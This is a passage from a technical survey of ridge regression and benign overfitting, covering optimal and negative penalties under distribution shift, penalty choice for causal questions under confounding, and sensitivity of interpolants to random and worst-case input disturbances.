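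Ridge regression loses a fraction τ/(τ + n vᵢ) of the coefficient in direction i. Let d be the vector of these lost amounts, and let δ be the test coefficients minus the training coefficients, which is zero under covariate shift. The excess risk then tends to

(d + δ)ᵀ Σ_test (d + δ) + F · (σ² + dᵀΣd),

where the noise factor F is

F = (1/n) tr[Σ_test Σ (Σ + μI)⁻²] / (1 − (1/n) tr[Σ² (Σ + μI)⁻²]).

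The first term is the error that shrinkage would cause if the fit contained no noise. The second is the fitted noise, which includes dᵀΣd alongside σ² because the signal that ridge regression misses acts like extra label noise. When the two covariances share eigenvectors, the numerator of F is the sum over directions that Mallinar and colleagues bound. The denominator is about 0.95 in the shared example, but when λ = 0 and the inputs have equal variance, it falls to zero as n approaches p.

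Raising λ makes d longer and F smaller, and Σ_test sets how much each change counts.

### Signals with no preferred direction

For a random θ* with no preferred direction, the best penalty is pσ²/‖θ*‖² under every test covariance. (In the paper's scaling this is (p/n)/SNR, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio ‖θ*‖²/σ².) With Gaussian coefficients and noise, ridge regression at this penalty computes the Bayesian posterior mean, the average of θ* given the data. This average has the smallest expected squared error in every direction, so changing how much each direction counts does not change the best penalty. The result holds for finite samples. It also does not need the Gaussian assumption, because ridge estimates are linear in the labels and their expected squared error depends on the coefficients and noise only through their variances.

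When the inputs have variance 1 in every direction, p/n = 2 and ‖θ*‖² = σ² = 1, the interpolant has an excess risk of 1.5, of which 0.5 comes from losing half the signal and 1 from fitting noise. Always predicting zero gives an excess risk of 1. The best penalty is λ = 2n, for which μ solves μ² − 3μ − 2 = 0, so μ is about 3.56 and the excess risk is μ/(1 + μ), or about 0.78. If the test inputs have a different covariance, all three excess risks, averaged over the directions of θ*, change in proportion to the average test variance. Tuning therefore reduces the average excess risk by the same proportion under every such shift.

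The formula requires estimates of ‖θ*‖² and σ², and *Optimal ridge regularization revisited* (Timmermans and Alvarez, 2026) shows that the obvious estimates can be far off. With 500 samples, 450 features, noise variance 1 and true coefficients of length 1, the best penalty was about 450. A preliminary ridge fit with a penalty of 1 gave coefficients of length 5.4, because they contained so much noise. Using that length in the formula gave a penalty of about 20 and a test error of 1.55, compared with 1.17 at the best penalty.

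Their alternative is to solve λ = σ²/m(λ), where m(λ) is a weighted average of the squared coefficients along the singular directions of the training inputs. With estimated coefficients and noise, this gave a penalty of about 148 and a test error of 1.23. The penalty was still much too small, but the error was close to the minimum. Timmermans and Alvarez leave distribution shift to future work. Their equation also cannot give a negative penalty, because they derive it from the error at the training inputs, where signal outside the span of those inputs has no effect.

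The assumption of no preferred direction matters a great deal. In the shared example, the signal lies in the strong directions, and the formula would give a penalty of 10,005, leaving about 1% of the signal.

### When the best penalty is negative

With more features than samples, the total penalty τ is positive even at λ = 0. If τ is larger than ideal, a negative λ can remove the excess. The matrix XXᵀ + λI must stay positive definite, so λ must be greater than minus the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ. This lower bound is about −8.1 in the shared example.

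The best penalty can be negative even without a shift. The expected squared error on a new label is then (σ² + dᵀΣd)/(1 − D), where D is the trace term in the denominator of F. A larger total penalty increases both the numerator and 1 − D. The best λ is negative if the numerator grows by a larger percentage than 1 − D at every λ ≥ 0. That requires low noise and a signal that lies mostly, though not exclusively, in high-variance directions. In one of the paper's examples, half of the signal's squared length lies in the direction of smallest variance, and the best penalty is still negative when the noise variance is 0.01.

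In the shared example, the best penalty is about 2.1 at the usual noise variance of 1 and about −6.5 at a noise variance of 0.01, where it lowers the excess risk from 0.0098 to 0.0027. The best penalty changes sign at a noise variance of about 0.58.

A shift can reverse the sign. With training inputs of variance 1 in every direction and no shift, the best penalty is always positive. For a test covariance whose average variance is t̄, the paper proves that it is negative if

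θ*ᵀ Σ_test θ* > t̄ · [‖θ*‖² + (p/(p − n))³ σ²].

Without noise, the best penalty is negative whenever the test inputs vary more along the signal than they do on average. With p/n = 2 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, their variance along the signal must be more than nine times the average. If it is 20 times the average, the interpolant has an excess risk of 6.25, mostly because it recovers only half of the coefficient along the signal. The best penalty, about −0.09n, reduces the excess risk to 5.9. The penalty of 2n that was best without the shift would raise it to 12.4.

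Changes in the coefficients can have the same effect. If the test coefficients are twice the training coefficients, δ points the same way as d, and shrinkage adds to an error that is already there. A negative penalty can then help even with fewer features than samples. Covariate shift alone cannot make the best penalty negative in that case, because τ is zero at λ = 0 and there is no shrinkage to subtract. (Confounded data can call for a stronger penalty instead, as the next section describes.)

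The table applies the formula to the shared example, with the usual noise variance of 1. The values at λ = 0 are slightly higher than the earlier estimates because the formula accounts for the unequal eigenvalues of the weak Gram matrix.

| Change at test | Excess risk, λ = 0 | Excess risk, λ = 2.1 | Best λ | Excess risk, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.062 | 0.061 | 2.1 | 0.061 |
| Strong × 2, weak × 0.1 | 0.106 | 0.109 | −2.4 | 0.104 |
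| Weak × 100 | 1.02 | 0.71 | 32 | 0.18 |

The shift in the second row reverses the sign of the best penalty, but choosing that penalty lowers the error by less than 2%. In the last row, the best penalty is positive and lowers the error by more than 80%. So we can infer little from the sign of the best penalty about how much tuning would reduce the error.

### Negative penalties on real data

Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020) were the first to report that the best penalty can be negative, in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*. They used ridge regression to predict ten clinical quantities from measurements of 3,116 genes in the livers of 64 rats. With 50 randomly chosen genes, the cross-validation error had a clear minimum at a positive penalty. With all the genes, the smallest penalty they tried was best for five of the ten quantities and nearly as good as the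 best for four others.

To explain this, they simulated 64 samples with one strong direction that carried the signal, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10. The best penalty was negative above roughly 600 features, and at 1,000 features it was −150. The large-sample formula gives the same best penalty, even though n is only 64. According to the formula, a penalty of −150 lowers the test error by only about 1%.

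In another simulation, Kobak and colleagues took 50 informative features and added random features unrelated to the labels. As they added more, the error of the minimum-norm interpolant first fell and then rose. The best explicit penalty crossed zero at about the number of random features that minimised this error. With fewer random features the implicit penalty was too small, and with more it was too large.

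They also tested MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, using 64 training images, 2,000 random features computed from the pixels, and the digit's value as the label. The best penalty, averaged over 80 of 100 training sets, was about −80. In the other 20, the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ was below 100, and the error diverged within the range of penalties they tried. A negative penalty that works on average can therefore produce a very large error on a particular training set.

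In a similar experiment with 1,000 features, *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* adds a shift by removing images of some digits from the test set. The table gives the best penalty in the paper's scaling (multiplying by 64 converts it). The last column comes from a simple calculation that assumes the ten digits are equally common.

| Digits removed from the test set | Best penalty | Variance of the remaining digit values |
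|---|---|---|
| None | 1.03 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 9.1 |
| 3, 4 | 0.00 | 9.9 |
| 2, 3, 4 | −0.48 | 10.1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.44 | 8.5 |

The penalty becomes steadily more negative only in the first four rows, not throughout as the paper's caption describes. The last value is positive, as the appendix confirms. The paper suggests that removing the 1s weakens the alignment between the signal and the test inputs.

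The spread of the labels may explain this more simply. Removing the digits 4, 3 and 2 leaves test labels that lie further from the middle, and shrinking predictions towards the average adds more error for those labels. Removing 1 as well lowers the label variance again. This is only a pattern in five numbers, and the experiment does not isolate the cause. Because no linear function of the features predicts the digits exactly, removing some digits also changes the best linear coefficients, so the experiment combines both kinds of shift.

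### Scaling up the interpolant

A negative penalty is a clumsy way to undo shrinkage because it enlarges the fitted coefficients most along the directions where the training inputs vary least, which contain mostly noise. In *Shrinkage to Infinity*, Freeman (2025) studies the cruder correction of multiplying the whole interpolant by a constant greater than 1.

In the shared example with noise variance 1, the best constant to multiply by is 1.04, while the best ridge penalty is positive. Multiplying by the constant enlarges the strong coefficients, which are too small, and the penalty reduces the noise in the weak ones. Each correction alone lowers the excess risk from 0.062 to 0.061. At noise variance 0.01, multiplying by 1.10 lowers the excess risk from 0.0098 to 0.0012, which is less than half the excess risk under the best negative penalty.

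Freeman proves that inflation helps when p grows faster than n, the signal lies mostly in high-variance directions and the noise is not too large. The proofs require the largest variance to be at most 1/(8n) of the total. This excludes the shared example, whose strong directions have variances far above that limit. At the limit, the interpolant keeps only about a ninth of a coefficient, so the best constant is around 9. Ranade and Sahai's predictor, which has to overshoot the training labels, corrects the same kind of shrinkage.

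One can easily estimate the constant by regressing the true labels of held-out examples on their predicted labels and taking the slope. To guarantee that this works, Freeman fits separate interpolants to many small subsets of the data and adds them up. Adding rather than averaging is correct because, in such high dimensions, an interpolant fitted to a tenth of the data recovers only about a tenth as much of each coefficient as one fitted to all the data.

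On the MNIST task of Kobak and colleagues, the best constant gave a slightly lower error than the best negative penalty. The results on two gene-expression data sets were mixed, and negative ridge regression was sometimes better. Inflation did not help on the rat-liver data.

All of this assumes that test inputs come from the training distribution. Under a shift, the best constant also changes. When the weak test variances in the shared example rise a hundredfold, the best constant is about 0.49. The excess risk is then 0.55, three times as high as with the best ridge penalty, because a single constant shrinks the strong coefficients along with the weak ones.

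*Beyond Negative-Ridge Endpoints* (2026) combines both corrections by running gradient descent with a negative penalty and stopping it early, at a point chosen using a separate validation sample. This can enlarge some coefficients while shrinking others. In a model with a strong signal direction, let r be the size of the weak variances relative to the strong one. The method's excess risk is at most of order r, whereas any allowed negative ridge penalty leaves an error of at least order √r. If r is 1/10,000, these orders are 1/10,000 and 1/100. Methods that only shrink leave an error that does not vanish.

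### More data with a tuned penalty

Adding training data can make the interpolant worse. The next table uses 600 features of variance 1 and ‖θ*‖² = σ² = 1. With more than 600 samples, λ = 0 gives ordinary least squares.

| Training samples | Excess risk, λ = 0 | Excess risk, best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.01 | 0.95 |
| 150 | 1.08 | 0.88 |
| 300 | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| 480 | 4.20 | 0.68 |
| 750 | 4.00 | 0.55 |
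| 1,200 | 1.00 | 0.41 |

*Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* proves that the risk at the best penalty never rises with more data, for any fixed shift in the covariance, the coefficients or both. The proof compares ridge regression with an average of many fits, each to a random subsample of k training examples. In the large-sample limit, the best such average over all values of k has the same risk as the best ridge fit to all the data, provided that each subsample fit may use the most negative penalty allowed. (Fitting subsamples adds implicit shrinkage, so without negative penalties the average could not match a ridge fit that needs less of it.)

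When more data arrive, every old subsample size remains available, and for each size, averaging over subsamples of the larger data set gives a lower risk. The minimum risk over all sizes can therefore only fall. The interpolant has no such guarantee because it is a single fit to all the data, and its noise peaks when n is close to p.

More data can still raise the error under a fixed positive penalty. When the inputs have equal variance and λ/n is held constant, the noise term peaks at p/n = 1 + λ/n, and with enough label noise this peak makes the total error rise over some range of sample sizes. (The published theorem attributes the peak to the bias, but in the paper's own risk formula it is in the variance.) On the MNIST task, the error at the best penalty fell steadily on all five test sets as the number of training images grew from 25 to 200.

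### Choosing the penalty without test labels

The guarantee applies to the best penalty for the test distribution, and ordinary validation does not provide the information needed to find it. Patil, Wei and colleagues prove in *Uniform Consistency of Cross-Validation Estimators for High-Dimensional Ridge Regression* that cross-validation correctly estimates the error on the training distribution over a range of penalties, including zero and negative ones. In the shared example, when the weak test variances rise a hundredfold, the best penalty is 32, but cross-validation would still choose about 2.1.

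Tuning λ on the training distribution is not enough here, because the risk there and the risk on the shifted inputs do not always rise and fall together. Raising λ from 2.1 to 32 doubles the excess risk on the training distribution, from 0.061 to 0.12, but reduces the risk on the shifted inputs by three quarters. LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2024) study when two such risks do move together in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*.

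Unlabelled test inputs can help. *SIMSHIFT* (2025), a benchmark for neural networks that stand in for physical simulations, uses importance weighting, which weights the error on each labelled training example by how much more likely its input is under the test distribution than under the training distribution. The weighted average has the right expected value under covariate shift, but with thousands of directions it is too noisy to be useful. If all 10,000 weak variances in the shared example rose by just 10%, a typical training example would have a weight of about e⁻²², less than a billionth, although the weights average 1. In a sample of 100, a few examples would dominate the estimate.

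*Pseudo-Labeling for Kernel Ridge Regression under Covariate Shift* (2023) does not use the weights. The method splits the labelled data in two and fits candidate models with different penalties to one part. It fits a separate model with a small penalty to the other part and uses it to predict labels for the unlabelled test inputs. The method then selects the candidate whose predictions are closest to these labels. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) extends the approach to other kinds of labels, such as yes-or-no outcomes.

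The small penalty matters because the predicted labels may be noisy but should not be systematically too small. But with more features than samples, the implicit penalty remains even at λ = 0. In the shared example, a model fitted to half of the data would keep only about 83% of each strong coefficient, so selecting with its labels would favour candidates that shrink too much. Nobody has yet proved that the method finds the right penalty when n and p grow in proportion.

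## Confounded data and predictions about interventions

Test labels are hardest to obtain when the test is an intervention that nobody has carried out. Suppose a government has records of people's schooling and income and wants to know how much an extra year at school would raise incomes. Rendsburg, Vankadara and colleagues point out in *A Consistent Estimator for Confounding Strength* (2022) that the parents' social position may affect both schooling and income. It is then a confounder, a common cause of the input and the label. If the records omit it, regression attributes its effect to schooling.

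Suppose an extra year of school raises yearly income by 1,000 euros, and people with an extra year also earn another 1,000 on average because their parents are better off. Regressing income on schooling then gives 2,000 euros per year of school. This figure is right for predicting a person's income from their schooling, because longer schooling is also a sign of better-off parents. But it is twice the effect of the government keeping someone in school for another year, since that doesn't make their parents better off.

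### Causal and confounding coefficients

Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning*, study this problem in a linear model with many inputs. Independent hidden causes z, each of variance 1, determine the inputs through a matrix M, and the label depends on both:

x = Mz, y = xᵀβ + zᵀα + ε.

The vector β holds the causal coefficients. Observing x also gives information about z, and the best prediction of zᵀα from x is xᵀΓ, where Γ = (MMᵀ)⁻¹Mα. The expected label after observing x is therefore xᵀ(β + Γ). Setting x by intervention removes its dependence on z, so the expected label is then xᵀβ. Regression on observational data estimates β + Γ rather than β, however much data is available.

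If the inputs set by intervention follow the training distribution, the causal excess risk of a fitted vector θ̂ is (θ̂ − β)ᵀΣ(θ̂ − β). Only the coefficients change in this case, by −Γ, so the previous section's formula applies with δ = −Γ.

Vankadara and colleagues measure the confounding strength by

ζ = Γᵀ(β + Γ) / ‖β + Γ‖².

The quantity ζ is the share of the learned coefficients that comes from confounding, measured along their own direction. In the schooling example, it is 1/2. When ζ is between 0 and 1, regression overstates the causal effect along that direction.

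A negative ζ means that regression understates the effect. For instance, if doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, the illness may hide half of a drug's benefit. Then β is twice β + Γ, and ζ is −1. If the illness more than cancels the benefit, patients on higher doses do worse on average, the learned coefficient has the wrong sign, and ζ is above 1. When ζ is exactly 1, the learned coefficients are perpendicular to the causal ones or, in the extreme case, the inputs have no effect.

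### Interpolation against predicting zero

The theorems assume independent input features of variance 1 and let p/n tend to a constant γ. For γ above 1, the causal excess risk of the minimum-norm interpolant tends to

‖β‖²(1 − 1/γ) + ‖Γ‖²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1),

where σ² is the variance of the label around xᵀ(β + Γ). The first and last terms are lost signal and fitted noise, as in ordinary prediction. The middle term is new: inside the span of the training inputs, the interpolant recovers β but picks up Γ along with it.

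Always predicting zero has a causal excess risk of ‖β‖², so the interpolant does better only if ‖β‖² − ‖Γ‖² exceeds σ²γ/(γ − 1). If that difference is positive but at most σ², the unpenalised fit can beat zero only with fewer features than samples. If Γ is longer than β (equivalently, ζ > 1/2), the unpenalised fit does worse than predicting zero at every sample size. Adding features then lowers the bias, but only because the model learns less of a vector that, on balance, makes its predictions worse.

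In the shared example, the interpolant can predict new records well but the effects of interventions poorly. Suppose the true coefficients are the sum of perpendicular vectors β and Γ, each of squared length 1/2 and both in the strong directions. The records look the same as before, and the interpolant still predicts new ones with an excess risk of about 0.059. However, its causal excess risk is about 0.47, only slightly below the 0.5 from predicting zero. The best explicit penalty for interventions is about 100 instead of 2, and it lowers the causal excess risk to about 0.26.

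### Shrinkage with unlimited data

The effect of a penalty is easiest to see without any noise from sampling. Take unlimited data, inputs of variance 1 in every direction, and perpendicular β and Γ of length 1. The unpenalised fit is β + Γ, so its causal excess risk is ‖Γ‖² = 1, no better than predicting zero. Multiplying the fit by a number s changes this to

(1 − s)² + s²,

where the first term is the lost part of β and the second is the remaining part of Γ. The minimum is at s = 1/2, where the risk is 0.5.

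Here ridge regression multiplies the coefficients by 1/(1 + λ/n), so the best penalty is λ = n, which halves them. In general the best multiplier is 1 − ζ, and for ζ between 0 and 1 the best penalty is nζ/(1 − ζ). This penalty grows in proportion to the sample size, while the best penalty for prediction, pσ²/‖β + Γ‖², does not.

Halving the fit does not separate cause from confounding, because β and Γ stay in the same proportion. The halved fit is midway between the full fit, which is wrong by Γ, and the zero vector, which is wrong by β, which is why half of the error remains.

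With limited data the same β and Γ give the following causal excess risks, computed from the limiting formula with σ² = 1.

| Training samples | λ = 0 | Best λ for prediction | Best λ for interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as many as features | 2.00 | 1.00 (λ = n) | 0.86 (λ ≈ 4.1n) |
| Twice as many as features | 2.00 | 1.00 (λ = 0.25n) | 0.67 (λ ≈ 1.5n) |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.00 (λ = 0) | 0.50 (λ = n) |

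The middle column is the same in every row because ζ is exactly 1/2. By the same formula, ridge regression tuned for prediction predicts interventions better than the zero prediction does if and only if ζ is below 1/2, at any ratio of features to samples.

### The best causal penalty

Vankadara and colleagues prove that the best penalty for interventions is larger than the best penalty for prediction when ζ is positive, equal to it when ζ is zero and smaller when ζ is negative. For a fixed observational distribution, the best penalty for interventions rises with ζ and becomes infinite at ζ = 1, where ridge regression does best by predicting zero.

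These results assume inputs of equal variance, but the sign of ζ matters more generally. With unlimited data and any covariance Σ, a small penalty shifts the ridge solution from β + Γ by −(λ/n)Σ⁻¹(β + Γ) and changes the causal excess risk by −2(λ/n)Γᵀ(β + Γ), both to first order. Σ cancels in the change in risk, so a small penalty reduces the risk exactly when ζ is positive.

The drug example, with ζ = −1, is the previous section's case of test coefficients twice as large as the training ones. With unlimited data and inputs of variance 1, the best penalty is then −n/2. With limited data, shrinkage still reduces fitted noise, so ζ has to be sufficiently negative before a positive penalty stops helping. The condition is

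−ζ‖β + Γ‖²/σ² ≥ γ max(1, γ)/(1 − γ)².

Vankadara and colleagues call this case "benign causal overfitting", but "benign" is a weaker claim here than elsewhere in the theory, because the interpolant's error need not tend to zero. For example, with twice as many features as samples, ζ = −1, β = 2(β + Γ), and a squared length of 4σ² for β + Γ, the condition holds with equality, so no positive penalty improves on the interpolant. Yet the interpolant's causal excess risk is 11σ², compared with 16σ² for predicting zero.

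They also prove that, among models that produce the same records and have the same value of βᵀΓ, the total causal risk rises with ζ at every positive penalty. This total includes ‖Γ‖², which is added to every predictor's error because the hidden causes become unpredictable once someone sets the inputs. Without that term, the ordering can reverse. If β and Γ are perpendicular and there are more than twice as many features as samples, the interpolant's excess risk falls as ζ rises, because β gets shorter and the interpolant misses less of it.

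A simulation with 300 features and 30,000 samples compared ordinary cross-validation with using a validation set drawn from the interventional distribution. Cross-validation was close to optimal without confounding but fell further behind as the confounding strength ζ increased.

The penalty should be weaker when the intervention is milder. If the government adds a year to everyone's schooling, for example, the original schooling still carries information about the parents. When the additions are random and have the same covariance as the inputs, the excess risk is the sum of the causal and ordinary excess risks. In the case with unlimited data, this sum is 3(1 − s)² + s², so the best multiplier is 3/4 instead of 1/2.

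### Independent causal mechanisms

Observational data alone do not determine ζ. The distribution of the records depends on β and Γ only through their sum, so the same records are compatible with any value of ζ, including 0 (no confounding), 1 (the inputs have no effect) and −1 (the causal coefficients are twice the learned ones).

To get further, researchers often assume independent causal mechanisms, meaning that the process by which the inputs affect the label carries no information about the processes that produce the inputs or the confounding. *Detecting confounding in multivariate linear models via spectral analysis* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2017) expresses this as a "generic orientation" of the causal coefficients relative to the eigenvectors of the input covariance. In the model above, one can express it by drawing α and β independently from distributions that favour no direction. Two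 such vectors are nearly perpendicular in high dimension (with 100 features, the cosine of the angle between β and Γ is typically about 0.1 or less if the inputs have equal variance). As the dimension grows, ζ therefore falls between 0 and 1, and interpolation is never optimal for interventions if there is any confounding.

Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on how the data arose. The doctors in the dose example violate it by prescribing the drug because it works against the illness, which aligns Γ with −β. Negative values of ζ can therefore occur in practice, and they are most likely where people chose the inputs with the outcome in mind.

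Independence also makes it possible to estimate ζ. If α has no preferred direction, the expected squared size of Γ along an input direction of variance v is proportional to 1/v, so confounding tilts the learned coefficients towards low-variance directions. The size of the tilt indicates how much confounding there is, but Rendsburg and colleagues stress that the vectors β and Γ themselves remain unknown.

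They also show that one such estimator, from Janzing and Schölkopf (2018), is generally biased unless there are many more samples than features. It uses the average of 1/v over all directions, and with twice as many samples as features, the estimate of that average is twice its true value. Rendsburg and colleagues derive a replacement that converges to the right value as n and p grow in proportion. It requires fewer features than samples, and it cannot work if all input variances are equal, since there is then no low-variance direction to tilt towards. But the theorems about the interpolant assume equal variances, and interpolation normally requires more features than samples. A user therefore could not set the causal penalty from an estimate of ζ in the setting the theorems cover.

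### Janzing's conjecture

*Causal Regularization* (Janzing, 2019) introduced the idea that causal questions need more shrinkage. Janzing noticed that confounding can produce the same error as overfitting. In ordinary regression, noise in a finite sample correlates with the inputs by chance, which shifts the fitted coefficients. With unlimited data and random hidden causes, the confounder's correlation with the inputs shifts them instead. If the matrix that mixes the hidden causes has the same distribution as a matrix of training samples, the two errors also have the same distribution, with the number of hidden causes replacing the sample size.

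Ridge regression should then work against both. If β and α are Gaussian with no preferred direction, the ridge solution with the right penalty is again the posterior mean on unlimited data. It also does better than uniform shrinkage when the input variances differ. Suppose half of the directions have variance 1, the other half have variance 0.1, and β and Γ again have length 1. Most of Γ then lies in the low-variance half. The best ridge penalty, about 0.18n, keeps 85% of each learned coefficient in the first half and 35% in the second, which reduces the squared distance to β from 1 to about 0.40.

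Janzing hoped to start a discussion about recommending "stronger regularization than criteria of statistical predictability suggest" for causal models, and added that this would not solve the hard problems of causal inference. Vankadara and colleagues call the recommendation a conjecture in their preprint and say their theorems resolve it, but they drop the word "conjecture" in the published version. They prove that the recommendation is right when ζ is positive, as it is under independent mechanisms, and wrong when ζ is negative.

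Cross-validation cannot find the causal penalty, because with unlimited data λ = 0 always predicts new records best. Janzing's method, ConCorr, first estimates ζ with the 2018 estimator. It then picks the penalty that makes the squared length of the fitted coefficients equal to (1 − ζ)‖β + Γ‖², the estimated squared length of β. This tends to shrink the coefficients too little, because part of their length still comes from Γ. In the worked case with unlimited data, even the exact ζ would give a multiplier of 0.71 and an error of 0.59 instead of 0.5.

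Janzing tested ConCorr on simulated data with 30 features, 30 hidden causes and 1,000 samples. A run counted as a success if the relative squared error was at least 0.05 below that of both the unpenalised fit and the zero vector, and as a failure if it was at least 0.05 above either. With ridge regression, ConCorr succeeded in 69% of runs and failed in 8%, while cross-validation succeeded in 8% and failed in 56%. The test favoured ConCorr because the simulated confounding matched its assumptions.

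Data with known causal coefficients are rare. In one experiment, a laptop screen showed a webcam image of nine pixels and a sensor measured the screen's light, while two lamps driven by the same random voltage disturbed both the webcam and the sensor. ConCorr clearly improved three of the nine cases where improvement was possible and made none worse. In another experiment, Janzing predicted the taste of red wine from its ingredients, leaving out alcohol, which acts as a confounder. The relative error fell from about 0.8 to 0.45 with ridge regression and to 0.35 with the lasso, which penalises absolute values instead of squares. The zero vector scores 0.5 on this scale, so most of the improvement with ridge regression came from shrinking the coefficients rather than getting them right.

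A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer objected that the paper gave users no way to check how much confounding remains after regularisation. The later theorems do not provide one either.

### Choosing the penalty with other data

The simulations in *Shrinkage priors for Bayesian Substitute Confounders* (2026) support the warning about cross-validation. Penalties tuned for prediction stayed close to zero, and their causal error was several times that of the best ridge penalty and hundreds of times that of the best penalty that varied by direction. Finding those best penalties required knowing the true causal effects, which a user would not know.

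Data from a second environment can partly replace that knowledge. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) starts from the predictor with the lowest average error across two environments and moves it towards a solution that depends on how the environments differ. Under certain conditions, that solution has the causal coefficients. Cross-validation becomes useful again for choosing how far to move the predictor, because the data now contain an actual shift.

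Interventions are better still, and they are easy to perform inside a neural network. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted linear regressions, known as probes, to read a quantity off a network's internal activations. They then changed the activations along each probe's direction and checked whether the output changed as it should. In a small network, the unpenalised probe had about a tenth of the ridge probe's error on held-out data, so cross-validation would have chosen it. That would have been the wrong choice, because intervening along its direction did almost nothing.

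They probed the language model Llama-2-7B for the birth years of named people, using 8,000 prompts and 4,096 activations. Intervening with the unpenalised probe gave a squared error of 13.7, the same as not intervening. A ridge penalty of 10,000, chosen by its effect under intervention, reduced the error to 7.1, and larger penalties increased it again. Unpenalised regression puts large weights on low-variance directions that correlate slightly with the birth year but that the network does not use, and the penalty shrinks those weights most. The problem is not a hidden common cause in the sense of Vankadara and colleagues, and none of these probes interpolates, because there are more samples than activations.

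## Random and worst-case disturbances of the inputs

Intervening on an input changes the outcome, but sensor noise or a few altered pixels in a photograph leave the correct answer unchanged. Any change they cause in the prediction is therefore an error, and its size depends on the norm of the fitted coefficient vector.

### Coefficient length as sensitivity

Let u be the disturbance. The model predicts (x + u)ᵀθ̂, while the best possible prediction is still xᵀθ*. The difference is

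xᵀ(θ̂ − θ*) + uᵀθ̂.

The first term is the ordinary prediction error. The second involves the fitted coefficients themselves and not their distance from the true ones, so even a model with the true coefficients makes errors on disturbed inputs. (Under covariate shift the label follows the input, and the second term would be uᵀ(θ̂ − θ*).)

If u is independent noise with mean zero and variance s² in every coordinate, squaring and averaging adds exactly s²‖θ̂‖² to the excess risk. If someone instead chooses u to do the most harm, within a maximum length a, then uᵀθ̂ can reach a‖θ̂‖ in size, with whichever sign makes the existing error worse. Writing e for xᵀ(θ̂ − θ*), the worst-case risk is the average of

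(|e| + a‖θ̂‖)² = e² + 2a‖θ̂‖·|e| + a²‖θ̂‖².

Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, derive a formula of this kind, with the error measured against the noisy label. They use it to show that the worst-case risk is at least the ordinary risk plus a²‖θ̂‖², and at most twice that sum.

In the shared example, the interpolant's squared length is about 10.5, compared with 1 for the true coefficients, mostly because of noise stored in the 10,000 weak coefficients. A disturbance of length 0.5 is about an eighth as long as a typical input. If its direction is random, its variance per coordinate is 0.25/10,005, and it adds about 0.0003 to an excess risk of 0.059. A worst-case disturbance of the same length adds at least 0.25 × 10.5 = 2.6. With Gaussian inputs, the worst-case risk is about 3.3, compared with 1 for always predicting zero.

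A worst-case disturbance has 10,005 times the squared effect of a random one, because a random direction in 10,005 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to θ̂. The same geometry also makes overfitting benign.

### Training on noisy inputs

Noise in the training inputs makes a model less sensitive. Suppose that it trains on very many noisy copies of each example, with fresh noise of variance s² in every coordinate and the label unchanged. By the same calculation as for test inputs, the expected squared training error of any θ is

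‖y − Xθ‖² + n s²‖θ‖².

This is the ridge objective with λ = ns². Long coefficient vectors amplify the noise, so the fit avoids them.

Noise has a larger effect with only one noisy copy of each example than with unlimited copies. If A is the noise matrix, the Gram matrix becomes (X + A)(X + A)ᵀ, which is close to XXᵀ + ps²I when p is much larger than n. The noise acts like an extra set of weak directions and adds ps² to the implicit penalty, whereas unlimited copies would add ns². In the shared example, noise of variance 0.001 in each coordinate doubles the implicit penalty from 10 to 20. The squared length of the coefficients falls from 10.5 to about 5.6, and the excess risk on clean inputs rises from 0.059 to about 0.067. With unlimited copies, the same noise would be equivalent to λ = 0.1 and would have almost no effect.

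The model trained on single copies still interpolates, because it fits the noisy labels exactly at the noisy inputs. Training on the clean inputs with an explicit penalty of 10 shrinks the strong coefficients by the same amount but reduces the squared length further, to about 3.2.

### Linear denoisers under shift

A linear denoiser is a matrix that estimates a clean image from a noisy one. In *Double Descent and Overfitting under Noisy Inputs and Distribution Shift for Linear Denoisers*, Kausik, Srivastava and Sonthalia (2023) take the minimum-norm matrix that best maps one noisy copy of each training image to its clean original. They examine how well it denoises images from a different distribution than the training images.

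The theory applies when the number of pixels p and the number of images n grow in proportion and all clean images lie in a subspace of fixed dimension. The training images need not be independent, and the test images can be any images in the same subspace. The results also cover ordinary regression with noisy inputs, provided the training labels are exact.

When the number of pixels p exceeds the number of images n, the denoiser loses a fraction ps²/(σᵢ² + ps²) of the signal in direction i, where σᵢ is the i-th singular value of the clean training images. This is ridge shrinkage with penalty ps², as in the single-copy calculation. Kausik and colleagues compare this denoiser with the matrix that minimises the expected training error over all possible noise, whose penalty is ns².

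The test error again has two parts: lost signal and test noise that passes through the denoiser. The noise part equals the noise variance times the squared Frobenius norm of the denoising matrix, so only the lost signal depends on the test images. If the σᵢ² grow faster than √n, the lost signal soon becomes negligible compared with the noise, and changing the test images hardly affects the error.

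Overfitting the training noise increases the denoiser's error. When γ = p/n is above 1, the error exceeds that of the matrix fitted to the expected noise by a fraction that tends to 1/(γ − 1), as long as the squared singular values grow more slowly than n. The error is twice as large when there are twice as many pixels as images, and a tenth larger when there are eleven times as many. Overfitting is therefore tempered at any fixed γ above 1, and the error peaks where p is close to n.

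Kausik and colleagues trained denoisers on CIFAR photographs and tested them on CIFAR, STL10 (another collection of object photographs) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They first projected the images onto 25 to 150 principal components of the training set so that the low-dimensional assumption held. The average error over at least 200 trials then differed from the formula by less than 1%. Without the projection, the formula still matched the shape of the curves, but its values were noticeably off.

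When p exceeds n, the formula is precise only if the total squared length of the training images grows more slowly than their number, so the images must get shorter on average as the data set grows.

### Vanishing excess risk and diverging worst-case risk

Hao and Zhang (2024) prove in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* that the minimum-norm interpolant can become increasingly vulnerable to worst-case disturbances of its inputs even as its accuracy on undisturbed inputs keeps improving.

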